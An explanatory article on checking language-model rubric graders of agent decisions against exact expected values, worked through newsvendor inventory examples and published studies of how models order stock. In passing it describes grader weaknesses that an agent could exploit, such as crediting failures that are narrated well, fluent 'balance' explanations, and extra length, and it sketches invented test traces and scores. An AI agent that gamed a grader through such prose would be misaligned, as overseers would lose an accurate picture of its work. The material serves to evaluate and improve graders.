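# Testing decision-quality rubric graders against computable expected value

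## Decision quality, rubric graders and expected value

A decision-quality rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a decision by how someone reached it rather than how it turned out. Decision analysis consultants and teachers wrote such lists for human decision makers. Developers of AI agents (language models that take many actions in a row towards a goal) now give comparable lists to a second language model, which reads what the agent wrote and did and returns a score. In ordinary use, those scores are hard to check because nobody knows what the best decision was. In some simulated problems, however, anyone who has the rules can compute what each available action is worth on average and check whether better actions get higher scores.

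The outcome of a decision is a poor substitute for its expected value, as a medical case shows. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told their subjects about a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician went ahead, and in one version of the story the man died. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the surgery, the operation offered an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, against 10 without it, not counting the relief from pain. On these figures the decision was sound, even in the version where the man died.

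Grading by results would penalize this physician. It would also reward the driver in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) who gets home without an accident after too many drinks. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* claims only that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes "on average", and luck takes many decisions to average out. To grade language models at poker by their winnings, *PokerSkill* (2026) used at least 5,000 hands per agent, at roughly seven to thirty cents a hand, as well as a statistical correction for luck.

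Even an average over many outcomes does not show which decision was at fault. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Decision-Centric Research* about agents that carry out scientific work, where a run may fail because of any of a series of choices or because of clumsy execution. There is also usually no way to see what would have happened under a rejected alternative, according to a University of Tulsa (2016) teaching text on decision analysis.

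Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably infer something about the decision from a bad outcome. They object to counting the outcome when the judge already has all the relevant information, which a simulator can supply.

### The four criteria

The framework comes from decision analysis, a term the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard coined for the practical side of statistical decision theory. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), Howard and three colleagues founded the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group in 1981. One of its clients, Myron Tribus, had embraced total quality management and helped establish "decision quality" as a way of working there. In 1988, Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* that decision quality concepts help make the analysis of a problem both effective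 and efficient.

Spetzler and colleagues list six requirements for decision quality: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, clear values and tradeoffs, relevant and reliable information, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. O'Reilly's *The Requirements for Decision Quality*, an extract from a book on the framework, groups alternatives, information and values as the "decision basis", which reasoning then turns into a choice. Four of the six matter most for agents in simulators: frame, alternatives, information and reasoning. Values matter less because the simulator's payoff rule settles them. Commitment matters less because the agent has to act in any case, but it isn't fully redundant, since models sometimes write one thing and do another. A rubric that omits commitment has to count that mismatch against reasoning.

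The frame covers the decision's purpose, its scope, and what the decision maker takes as given. Spetzler and colleagues give the example of a company choosing a new marketing strategy. A good frame for that choice covers pricing, distribution, products and target customers, while a bad one covers only the mailing schedule for catalogues. The narrow frame would be fine if the company only had to decide the mailing schedule. Alternatives are the things the decision maker could do. Someone who wants to expand sales in Quebec has good alternatives if they set out three distinct ways to enter the market, each with its own risks and rewards, and poor ones if they simply sign with a distributor they have dealt with before.

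Information is whatever bears on the choice, including how certain it is. For example, a 70% chance that a new technology will succeed by next March, based on current evidence and three experts' estimates, is good information, while "There's a good chance that this new technology will work" is weak. Reasoning combines the other elements into a defensible choice, for instance by showing that one alternative has half the uncertainty and twice the potential value of the rest. A model reasoned badly in a simulated import business in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026). It had been out of stock for two weeks and had correctly diagnosed a blocked port, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, even though those units were stuck behind the port.

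How a rubric combines its criteria matters as much as which criteria it uses. In the original framework, a decision is only as good as its weakest element. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) has the user rate each element from 0 to 100% and take the lowest rating as the overall score. Most rubric scores for AI agents are weighted averages, which can rank decisions differently. For example, a decision rated 90, 90, 90 and 20 beats one rated 70 on every element if the ratings are averaged with equal weights (72.5 to 70), but loses if only the lowest rating counts (20 to 70).

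On this scale, an element reaches 100% when improving it further would not be worth the resources required, so information can get full marks without being complete. In a simulator, one can calculate this point by comparing how much another observation would improve later choices with the resources it would use.

### How a rubric grader produces a score

A rubric grader is a language model that receives a description of the task, a record of what the agent did, the agent's written reasons (its reasoning trace) and one or more criteria with a scale. It returns a mark for each criterion. A fixed formula then combines the marks, usually

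score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where sₖ is the mark on criterion k and wₖ its weight. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, follows this pattern. Each task has between 3 and 13 criteria, and the grader runs once per criterion over the complete record, screenshots included. Other designs put the whole rubric into one prompt. That saves calls, but the order of the criteria can sway the marks, so *MCP-Bench* (2025), which grades agents on planning and choice of tools, shuffles the order and collects five sets of scores.

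Nobody would go to this trouble if a program could simply check the result. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes such a check, a test suite for code for example, as the cleanest signal there is, and treats model judges as the replacement where none exists. It also describes their costliest mistake, which is to give credit for a failure because the agent narrated it well. An answer key written by experts is the other possibility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, considered one for a study of insurance claims and gave it up as too costly and too dependent on which experts one asks. (He measures instead how consistently an agent's choices follow expected utility.)

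Most evidence that rubric graders work shows that they agree with people. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which examines the values that agents act on, three psychologists and a model scored 100 agent records with the same rubric. The model's scores matched theirs exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between human scores and a model's scores for reasoning. But that model had the correct verdict, the relevant facts and an example of correct reasoning, so its task was closer to checking answers against a key.

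Agreement between a grader and human raters is useful, but it cannot show whether the grader's scores track the value of the decisions, because people and models may both favor the same fluent but mistaken reasoning. Baron and Hershey's subjects also rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the outcome was good. Checking for errors that people and models share requires a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

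### Action value and regret

Expected value supplies such a standard, once it is clear whose knowledge it assumes. Let h be the agent's information set, meaning everything the agent could know at the moment of choice: the rules, its observations so far and its own earlier actions. A reading that sat on the agent's screen belongs to h even if the agent overlooked it. Hidden facts and later events do not. The action value of an action a is then

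Q(h,a) = the expected total payoff from now on, given h, if the agent takes a and then plays on in a stated way.

The best available action sets the state value, V(h) = maxₐ Q(h,a), and the regret of the action actually chosen is the shortfall from it:

g = V(h) − Q(h,a).

Regret is zero for a best action and positive for any other. In the bypass case, h contains the diagnosis and the percentages. Q(h, operate) is 13.8 years and Q(h, do not operate) is 10, so V(h) is 13.8. The regret of operating is therefore zero, and the regret of not operating would have been 3.8 years.

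The realised payoff is a single draw from the possibilities over which Q averages. A patient who survives gets 15 years, 1.2 more than the expected value, and a patient who dies gets none, 13.8 fewer than expected. These deviations are luck, and they cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities (0.92 × 1.2 = 0.08 × 13.8). A grade based on the realised payoff therefore measures the sum of the physician's decision quality and luck, and in a single case luck can easily be the larger part.

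The phrase about playing on makes no difference in the bypass case, where no further decisions remain. In a longer problem, an action's value depends on the decisions that follow it. An opening that works well for an expert may be a blunder for an agent that cannot follow it up. Whoever computes the values therefore has to name a reference policy, the rule for acting whose action values serve as the standard. This policy may be optimal or only close to it.

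A reference policy can also be flawed because it uses information that was unavailable when the decision was made. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tests language models as inventory managers, and Deb and Krishnan point out that its reference is the best order in hindsight, computed from the demand that occurred. A manager who orders the amount with the highest expected value therefore scores worse than the reference whenever demand differs from that amount, so the score includes the luck that expected value was meant to remove.

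### Where the values are exact

Three methods give exact values, and the simplest is a formula. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing the day's demand. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) notes that the best order has a closed form. The best order depends on the cost of ordering one unit too few, the cost of one too many and the distribution of demand.

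Where there is no formula but only a few things can happen, one can list every possibility and add them up. Another of Baron and Hershey's cases shows how. A patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B. Surgery always cures A and cures B a third of the time, provided the physician treats the right disease. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of A cases and 80% of B cases; Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. The chance of a cure is

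Test 1: 0.5 × 0.92 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 × ⅓ = 0.593

Test 2: 0.5 × 0.86 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98 × ⅓ = 0.593

The tests have the same expected value, though few people would guess this from the percentages. A grader that firmly preferred one would be neither right nor wrong by that measure. A comparison of grader scores with expected values should therefore exclude pairs of actions whose values are equal or differ too little for their order to matter.

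Longer problems need dynamic programming, which starts from the final step, where the values are obvious, and works backwards. Howard's policy iteration, a dynamic programming method he invented for his doctorate, starts from any policy, computes its values, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is exact when the rules are known and the number of states is manageable.

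Lack of computing time is the usual obstacle to calculating expected value exactly. If part of the world is hidden, the agent's history grows with every observation, and one has to replace it with a set of probabilities over the hidden states. One can sometimes update those probabilities exactly even when planning with them is approximate. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver guaranteed to converge to equilibrium for a small version of poker, but falls back on a neural approximation for Limit Texas Hold'em. Chess has no hidden information or chance, but it is far too large to enumerate, so an engine's evaluation of a move is an estimate. For a simulated spacecraft, one can run the simulator onward from a given moment, but a single run yields one realised payoff, and approximating Q requires averaging many runs.

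An approximate reference is good enough to tell a blunder from a good move, but it is less useful when two actions differ in expected value by less than the reference's error.

### What existing studies have tested

No published study appears to have used a model to score individual decisions on frame, alternatives, information and reasoning, and then compared the scores with exact action values for the same decisions. Existing work covers parts of this test.

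Dai and colleagues come closest in their choice of grader. They had a model score player models' poker reasoning from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it goes beyond rules of thumb, whether its facts are right, and whether the action follows from it. They also counted the chips each player model won. Both measures are averaged per model, so they do not show whether a well-scored piece of reasoning led to a low-regret bet. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) checks model judges against true rewards in a simulated lander, but those judges read accounts of what happened next, not the agent's reasons. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) holds decision quality fixed and varies the outcome to see whether luck affects an agent's next choice.

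In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of studies on chess. They classify move quality, the correctness of an explanation, and the explanation's faithfulness to the process behind the move as separate measures, and warn that a strong move is not necessarily evidence of planning.

Zeng and colleagues score 2,000 single decisions, such as whether a research project has enough evidence or should change direction. Their correct answers come from written rules, not expected values. A very small model trained on cases with those labels agreed with the rules 89.4% of the time on a research field it had not seen in training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a far larger general model without that training, agreed with them 36.4% of the time. Without expected values, we can't tell whether the gap arises because the general model decides badly or because the rules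 contain conventions nobody could guess from the case.

Deb and Krishnan's STOCKTAKE comes closest to the full test. An agent runs an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks while six hidden factors, including demand, port congestion and a supplier's health, switch between normal and bad conditions. The agent sees only noisy signs of these factors. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20. Each week the agent must place an order, which can be for zero units, and write down its reasons.

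The reference policy works from the same weekly observations as the agent. It keeps exact probabilities for each hidden factor, samples about 200 possible futures from them, tries a short menu of actions against every one, and takes the cheapest. A much cruder rule, which tops stock up to a fixed level and ignores all symptoms, marks the bottom of the scale:

skill = (cost of crude rule − cost of agent) / (cost of crude rule − cost of reference)

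On one run the crude rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude Sonnet 5's skill was 0.26. Separately, a small grading model without access to the hidden facts read the agent's written reasons for each week and noted which of the six factors the agent had named as a current problem.

The diagnoses were good and nearly uniform. All four models in the study noticed between 84% and 88% of the bad spells, usually in the week they began. Their costs were another matter:

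| Model | Bad spells noticed | Average delay (weeks) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 |

The two models that were quickest to identify what was wrong, out of four, did worse overall than a rule that ignores symptoms. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units, though 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. A rubric that rewarded correct diagnosis would have scored these models within four points of each other, and one that rewarded speed would have favoured the two that did worse than the rule. This is a serious warning against using the information criterion alone. It applies less to a rubric that also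 marks reasoning, since a careful grader might well have objected to the order for 80 units.

The study has limits as a test of graders. The grading model only ticks off named factors and does not judge the frame, alternatives or reasoning. When a second model repeated the labelling on 100 weeks, the two models agreed on the complete list of factors in 43% of the weeks, and on the part used in the results in 89%. The reference policy knows the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents get only a description in words, so it has somewhat more information than they do. It is also not optimal, since 33 of 196 runs beat it. The skill score compares realised costs over 26 weeks. Both policies face the same shocks, which removes much of the luck, but the score evaluates the whole run rather than any single order.

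That last gap looks possible to close with Deb and Krishnan's existing components. Each week their reference policy estimates an average cost for every action on its menu, giving a set of approximate action values. Running the same routine from the agent's own stock position, with the agent's actual order added to the menu, could give a regret for that week. The 200 runs contain 5,200 weekly orders, each with written reasons that a four-criterion grader could score.

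## Inventory orders: a full comparison worked with numbers

In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing the day's demand and pays for every unit, sold or not. Leftovers are worthless by evening, and customers who arrive after the stock runs out leave with nothing. No later decision depends on the order, so no reference policy is needed, and a short formula gives the expected profit of every possible order.

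### The critical ratio

Suppose the seller has decided on q units and is considering one more. If demand turns out higher than q, the extra unit sells and earns the price minus the cost, p − c. If demand is q or less, the extra unit goes to waste and loses c. Write F(q) for the probability that demand is at most q. On average the extra unit is worth

(1 − F(q)) × (p − c) − F(q) × c = (p − c) − F(q) × p.

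This is positive for small orders and shrinks as the order grows. The seller should stop where it reaches zero:

F(q*) = (p − c) / p.

The right-hand side is the critical ratio. *AIM-Bench* writes it as the cost of ordering one unit too few divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of ordering one too many, which gives the same number here. With a price of 12, a cost of 3 and no salvage value, the ratio is 9/12 = 0.75, so the seller should order enough to meet demand in full on three days out of four. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, that order is 225.

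Regret also requires the expected profit of the other orders. The x-th unit sells only if demand reaches x, which has probability 1 − x/300. Adding this up from 0 to q gives expected sales of q − q²/600, so

expected profit = 12 × (q − q²/600) − 3q = 9q − q²/50.

At 225 this comes to 1,012.5. Subtracting the expected profit of any other order leaves

regret = (q − 225)² / 50.

| Order | Expected profit | Regret | Profit if demand is 100 |
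|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 1,012.5 | 0 | 525 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 12.5 | 600 |
| 150 | 900 | 112.5 | 750 |
| 300 | 900 | 112.5 | 300 |

On a day with demand of 100, a seller who ordered 150 earns 750, while a seller who ordered 225, the best possible decision, earns 525. An order of 150 earns more than an order of 225 whenever demand is below 168.75, which happens 56% of the time. It is still the worse order because it earns at most 225 more on those days and as much as 675 less on other days.

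### Four answers and their scores

Suppose four agents face this problem, and a rubric grader marks each answer out of 10 on frame, alternatives, information and reasoning. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four marks. The answers and marks are invented.

The first agent states in two lines that the critical ratio is 0.75 and the order should therefore be 225. The second also calculates 225 but reduces the order to 200 after a long passage on the risk of leftover stock. The third discusses the possible costs of a low, a medium and a high order, then chooses 150, the average demand, as a balance between them. The fourth writes that running out would be unforgivable and orders 300.

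| Order | Regret | Frame | Alternatives | Information | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 150 | 112.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 112.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Four answers make six pairs. The orders of 150 and 300 have equal regret, so that pair drops out. Five remain:

| Pair | Regret gap | Order with the higher total | Correct |
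|---|---|---|---|
| 225 and 200 | 12.5 | 200 | no |
| 225 and 150 | 112.5 | 150 | no |
| 225 and 300 | 112.5 | 225 | yes |
| 200 and 150 | 100 | 150 | no |
| 200 and 300 | 100 | 200 | yes |

Pairwise accuracy is 2 out of 5, or 40%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. Weighting each pair by its regret gap gives 212.5 out of 437.5, or 48.6%. The weighted figure is higher because one of the three mistakes, preferring 200 to 225, would cost the seller very little.

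Neither figure measures how well the scores work for choosing a single answer. This grader would choose the order of 150, with a regret of 112.5, while choosing at random would give an average regret of 59.4. A grader can therefore be only slightly worse than chance on weighted pairs and still be much worse than chance at choosing an answer, because the choice depends only on which answer scores highest.

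On the day when demand was 100, the realised profits were 750, 600, 525 and 300, in the same order as the grader's totals of 9, 8, 6 and 3. Any demand of 150 or less produces the same ranking, so on half of all days a check against realised profit would reveal no error in this grader.

### Comparing answers within a problem

Pooling the answers from many problems and correlating score with regret can make a useless grader look excellent, because the grader may only be detecting which problems are easy. Suppose an easy problem has three answers with regrets of 0, 5 and 10, which the grader scores 7, 8 and 9, and a hard problem has three answers with regrets of 100, 105 and 110, which it scores 2, 3 and 4. The grader ranks every pair within each problem backwards. Yet across all six answers, the correlation between score and regret is −0.92, and a good grader should also produce a strong negative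 correlation.

Difficulty can also mislead in the other direction. In the simulated import business built by Deb and Krishnan, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the disrupted weeks it diagnosed correctly and 19% of those it missed. The other three models showed the same pattern. Disruptions severe enough to notice are also severe enough to drain the stock, and Deb and Krishnan do not conclude that diagnosis causes stockouts. A grader that rewarded correct diagnosis would therefore appear to reward bad weeks.

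The cleanest remedy is to compare only answers to the same problem, whether from several agents or from one agent tested several times. Where that is impossible, a statistical adjustment can help. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people played inventory games with different kinds of computer advice. They estimated the difficulty of each game and the skill of each person before comparing the kinds of advice.

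Problems also differ in how much profit is available. If the cost in the worked example rises from 3 to 9, expected profit becomes 3q − q²/50, the best order falls to 75, and the best expected profit is only 112.5. An order of 150 again has a regret of 112.5, but this is now 100% of the best expected profit, up from 11% when the cost was 3. An analyst who weights pairs by regret should therefore divide each gap by the best expected profit in that problem (provided it is not close to zero), or the problems with the largest sums of money will dominate the result.

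Near ties need a rule fixed in advance. The profit curve is flat at the top, and every order from 203 to 247 comes within 1% of the best expected profit. Under a 2% threshold, the pair of 225 and 200 is a near tie, and the invented grader ranks 2 of the remaining 4 pairs correctly. Near ties are still worth examining. A gap in scores between two orders of almost equal value isn't necessarily an error, because the reasoning behind them can differ in quality. But a grader that consistently favours the longer answer in such pairs is probably rewarding length.

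Marks for single criteria can contradict the total. In the invented table, the reasoning marks alone put all five pairs in the right order, while the marks for alternatives put one pair in the right order and three in the wrong order, and tie on the fifth. The two-line answer lists no options, although the critical ratio comes from comparing every order from 0 to 300. A criterion that counts options on the page will therefore penalise the agent whose method compared the most options. Changing how the marks combine does not fix this. If the lowest mark becomes the total, as on the Strategic Decisions Group's scale, the four answers get 2, 7, 6 and 2, and the best order ties for last.

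Finally, pairs from the same problem are not independent. A hundred problems with six pairs each give at most a hundred independent cases, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole problems. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) studies bias in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It takes this precaution by first averaging each item's results over model families, so that its 30 test items remain the independent units.

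### What language models ordered

The invented order of 150 imitates a real mistake called mean anchoring, the habit of starting from average demand and moving too little towards the best order. Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon documented it in people in 2000. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) repeated their experiment with GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, a small open model. The price was 12, the cost was 3 or 9, and demand was uniform from 1 to 300. In each of 15 rounds, the model placed an order, explained it, and was then shown the demand and its profit. Liu and colleagues ran every condition ten times with different demand sequences.

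The expected profits below come from applying the formulas above to each average order, ignoring the trivial difference between demand that starts at 0 and demand that starts at 1.

| | Average order, cost 3 (best 225) | Expected profit (best 1,012.5) | Average order, cost 9 (best 75) | Expected profit (best 112.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
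| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |
| People (2000) | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |

When stock was cheap, GPT-4 and GPT-4o lost less than 5% of the available profit, so overlooking their error would barely lower a grader's score in a regret-weighted comparison. When stock was expensive, the average orders of all three models were large enough to lose money, and ordering nothing would have been better. The true average losses were larger still, because orders that vary around an average earn less than ordering that average every time. A test of graders should include problems like the expensive-stock one, where poor orders lose money.

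Mean anchoring does not fully explain the second result, because it should pull an order up from 75 towards 150 but not past it. Liu and colleagues found that these models often justified high orders by pointing to the sales they might otherwise lose.

*AIM-Bench* measures anchoring on a scale. It models an order as

q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ),

where μ is average demand and α is the anchor factor: 0 for the best order, 1 for an agent that does not move from the average at all. At the prices in the worked example, regret is 112.5 × α². Unlike the multi-period task in the same benchmark, where the reference order is computed in hindsight, this test uses the order with the highest expected profit. Over 20 rounds with cheap stock, GPT-4o had anchor factors of 1 and 0.925, depending on whether the prompt spoke of profits or of costs. GPT-4.1 had 0.405 and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring.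 DeepSeek-V3 had 1.375, which means that it moved away from the best order. A prompt asking for slow, reflective thinking reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's factor from 0.7 to 0.255. At the worked prices, that would cut its regret from 55 to 7.

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) reports a contrary result for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 30 rounds each as 40 simulated people, and their orders clustered tightly around the optimum. The instructions included worked examples of how to calculate profit, which may have nudged the models into calculating, and costs and prices varied between rounds. Nobody has run the two set-ups side by side, so the reason for the difference is a guess. At the least, the finding that GPT-4o anchors on the mean applies to the model with a particular prompt.

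Demand chasing, the second well-known mistake, means moving today's order towards yesterday's demand. When the seller knows the distribution and each day is an independent draw, yesterday's demand is irrelevant to today's order. Liu and colleagues found that after the largest misses in one condition, GPT-4o moved its order towards the previous demand every time, while people did so 17% of the time. *AIM-Bench* measured the correlation between each order and the previous day's demand, and found much less chasing in models than in people.

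The choice of measure may account for some of this disagreement. An agent could ignore demand and order 150 or 200 at random each day. After a day at 200, demand has probably fallen short of the order, and the next order can only stay the same or drop. When this agent changes its order, it therefore moves "towards demand" 58% of the time. The correlation does not have this bias. The bias cannot explain a rate of 100%, but it does mean that a movement towards demand is not always a reaction to demand. A grader has an advantage because it can check whether the trace cites yesterday's sales as a reason.

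### When the formula is in the prompt

Liu and colleagues also told the models the critical-ratio formula. GPT-4o then settled near the best order immediately, but GPT-4 did not. With uniform demand and a cost of 9, GPT-4's orders moved about 1.2 units further from the best order each round. In another condition, the models had the formula and demand ran from 901 to 1,200, so any order in that range was certain to make a profit. With a cost of 3, the best order was 1,125. GPT-4o ordered 1,126 on average, GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and LLaMA-8B ordered 1,002.

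The results support a weaker claim than the abstract of *Large Language Newsvendor* makes, which is that the biases persist even with the formula and must therefore come from the models' architecture. Most of the error went away for two of the three models between the first condition and this one. GPT-4o's shortfall fell from 49 units to zero, and GPT-4's fell from 43 to 13. Only LLaMA-8B got worse, from 77 to 123, and Liu and colleagues found calculation errors in its traces, such as a ratio of 0.25 where the prices gave 0.75. The demand range also changed between the two conditions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the formula.

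The written reasons matter most for a rubric grader, and they were often better than the orders. Their main theme was "balance". In one round where the best order was 75, GPT-4o ordered 230, which loses 368 on average, and explained that it wanted to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization". The explanation sounds prudent and mentions both kinds of error, but it would fit an order of 20 or 290 equally well. A grader that rewards considering both sides would give it credit.

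GPT-4, by contrast, tended to calculate an answer and then depart from it. In one trace, it gets 225 from the formula but writes, "I adjust to 210 to mitigate surplus risk". With a cost of 3, this adjustment reduces average profit by 4.5, less than half a percent of the available profit. However, Liu and colleagues place the remark in the condition with a cost of 9, where the formula gives 75 and an order of 210 loses 252 on average. Either GPT-4 used the wrong cost or the paper attached the quotation to the wrong condition. The grader has to check the numbers against the problem, because the same explanation can accompany a nearly optimal order or one that loses money.

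GPT-4 also wrote about managing risk in the condition where no order could lose money, although the prompt had asked for the highest cumulative profit. A rubric should treat this as a framing error, since the agent replaced the goal it was given with another. This would not apply if the payoff rule penalised variation in profit, because ordering less might then be right.

### Inventory agents in 2026

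These models are several generations old, and the older studies also provide little evidence about reasoning models. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment and eight others with models including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They excluded reasoning models so that differences in hidden reasoning would not confound the comparison.

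Well-specified inventory problems are no longer hard for a current model that can run code. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave gpt-5.6-sol a Python sandbox and one plain prompt per problem. The problems were much harder than the newsvendor problem, with delivery delays, two suppliers, or a warehouse feeding several shops. On the six problems with two suppliers, the model's solutions matched the exact optimum from dynamic programming. On 19 problems with fixed delivery delays, its solutions cost 1.3% less on average than the best method the source paper had tested on each problem, though that paper had not tried every known method. Results differed sharply among four models released within eight months of one another, so these findings will probably soon be out of date.

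Models have done less well when placing orders one at a time without first writing a program. Baek, Fu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast on 1,320 inventory problems, some with invented demand and some with sales data from the clothing chain H&M. The agent saw past demand and had to infer the rest. The problems had critical ratios of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, and an agent that understands the ratio should have stock left over more often as it rises. A standard ordering rule ended 47% of periods with stock left over at the lowest ratio and 60% at the highest, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 74% and 76% of periods. Delivery delays prevent these percentages from matching the ratios exactly, so only the size of the change is informative. Gemini 3 Flash's orders barely depended on what an error would cost.

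A grader that scores one decision at a time can miss this, because a generous order with a sensible explanation can look fine on its own. The fault shows only when the same agent places much the same order after the costs have changed. Pairs of problems that differ only in cost would expose it.

In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash did better than the standard rule when some deliveries went missing. It detected the losses and reordered, earning 35% of the profit possible with perfect foresight and no leftover stock, against 15% for the rule. When demand was steady apart from random noise, the rule earned 80% and the model 65%, partly because the model treated noise as trends. Giving the model the rule's recommendation and allowing it to change the order produced the best average, 54%. *SabreAgent* (2026) has since raised the average to 63% on the same problems by using a language model to design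 the ordering policy in advance.

The agents in Deb and Krishnan's study also misjudged how strongly to respond. GPT-5.4 named the freight price spikes in its written reasons, but in 87% of the runs with a spike, it never locked in a freight rate. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to respond too strongly. In each of the nine runs where it did worse than the crude ordering rule, it spent more on air freight alone than the whole difference between them. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the reasons for them were presumably sound, if incomplete.

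It is unsettled whether longer reasoning reduces anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* compared reasoning models with matched models from the same families and found no reduction in bias. The reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on its bias measure (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). The models generally moved away from the human biases, except for anchoring. By contrast, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to choose rationally between gambles, while conversational models were significantly less rational. The tasks may explain the difference. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced models often answer rationally when a task concerns beliefs, but become more human-like when it concerns preferences. A newsvendor order involves both, because the agent must find the right quantile of demand and then accept a fair chance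 of unsold stock.

The test therefore needs more than one answer per agent. Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, studied the MIT Beer Game, in which four firms in a chain order from one another. An off-the-shelf reasoning model did better than human teams, but its decisions varied from run to run, and that instability grew along the chain. This variation helps in testing a grader, because repeated runs of one problem supply answers with different regrets. On the plain newsvendor problem, a strong model may return 225 every time, which leaves the grader no differences to rank.

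### Whether the grader reads the reasoning

A grader that can solve the problem can ignore the reasoning in a trace. It can compute the best order (225) and give high marks to any trace whose order matches. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this because it rewards graders that do it. To detect it, we can use four equally fluent traces that combine sound or unsound reasoning with a good or bad order. The invented scores below show how three extreme graders would rate these traces.

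| Reasoning | Order | Grader that marks only the reasoning | Grader that marks only the order | Grader that marks only fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 225 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Sound | 150 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Unsound | 225 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Unsound | 150 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Four of the six pairs differ in regret. Counting a tied score as half, the grader that marks only the order gets all four right, and the other two get 50% each. The order-only grader therefore agrees most with expected value, although it never read the reasoning, and the reasoning-only grader does no better by this measure than the one swayed by style. The average scores do distinguish the graders. Moving from unsound to sound reasoning adds 6 points for the reasoning-only grader and none for the others, while moving from an order of 150 to one of 225 adds 6 points for the order-only grader alone.

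Ordinary answers cannot show whether a grader marks reasoning separately from the order, because good reasoning and good orders usually occur together. The mixed cases have to be written by hand. Unsound reasoning for 225 is easy to write: yesterday 225 customers came, so order 225. The answers that order 150 take more care. One uses a mistaken cost of 6, correctly derives a ratio of 0.5, and orders 150. Its information mark should fall and its reasoning mark should stay high. Another works out 225 but then orders 150 without explanation. Its facts are right, but the order does not follow from them, so its reasoning mark should fall. Each flaw belongs to a particular criterion, so the test can check whether the grader lowers the right mark.

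The traces should match in length, tone and number of calculations. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in model judges, describes one bias toward answers that appear precise or detailed, even when the precision is wrong, and another toward answers with explanations that add nothing. If the sound traces also contained more arithmetic, a grader with these biases would seem to recognise good reasoning.

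Another check is to change the problem while keeping the answer fixed. The trace still derives 0.75 and orders 225, but the cost in the task description rises from 3 to 9, so the order now loses 337.5 on average. A grader that checks the trace against the task should give much lower marks, while one that responds to the prose will give the same marks as before. A second test is to delete the order, along with any line that states it, and ask for marks on the rest. A grader that relies on comparing orders then has nothing to compare.

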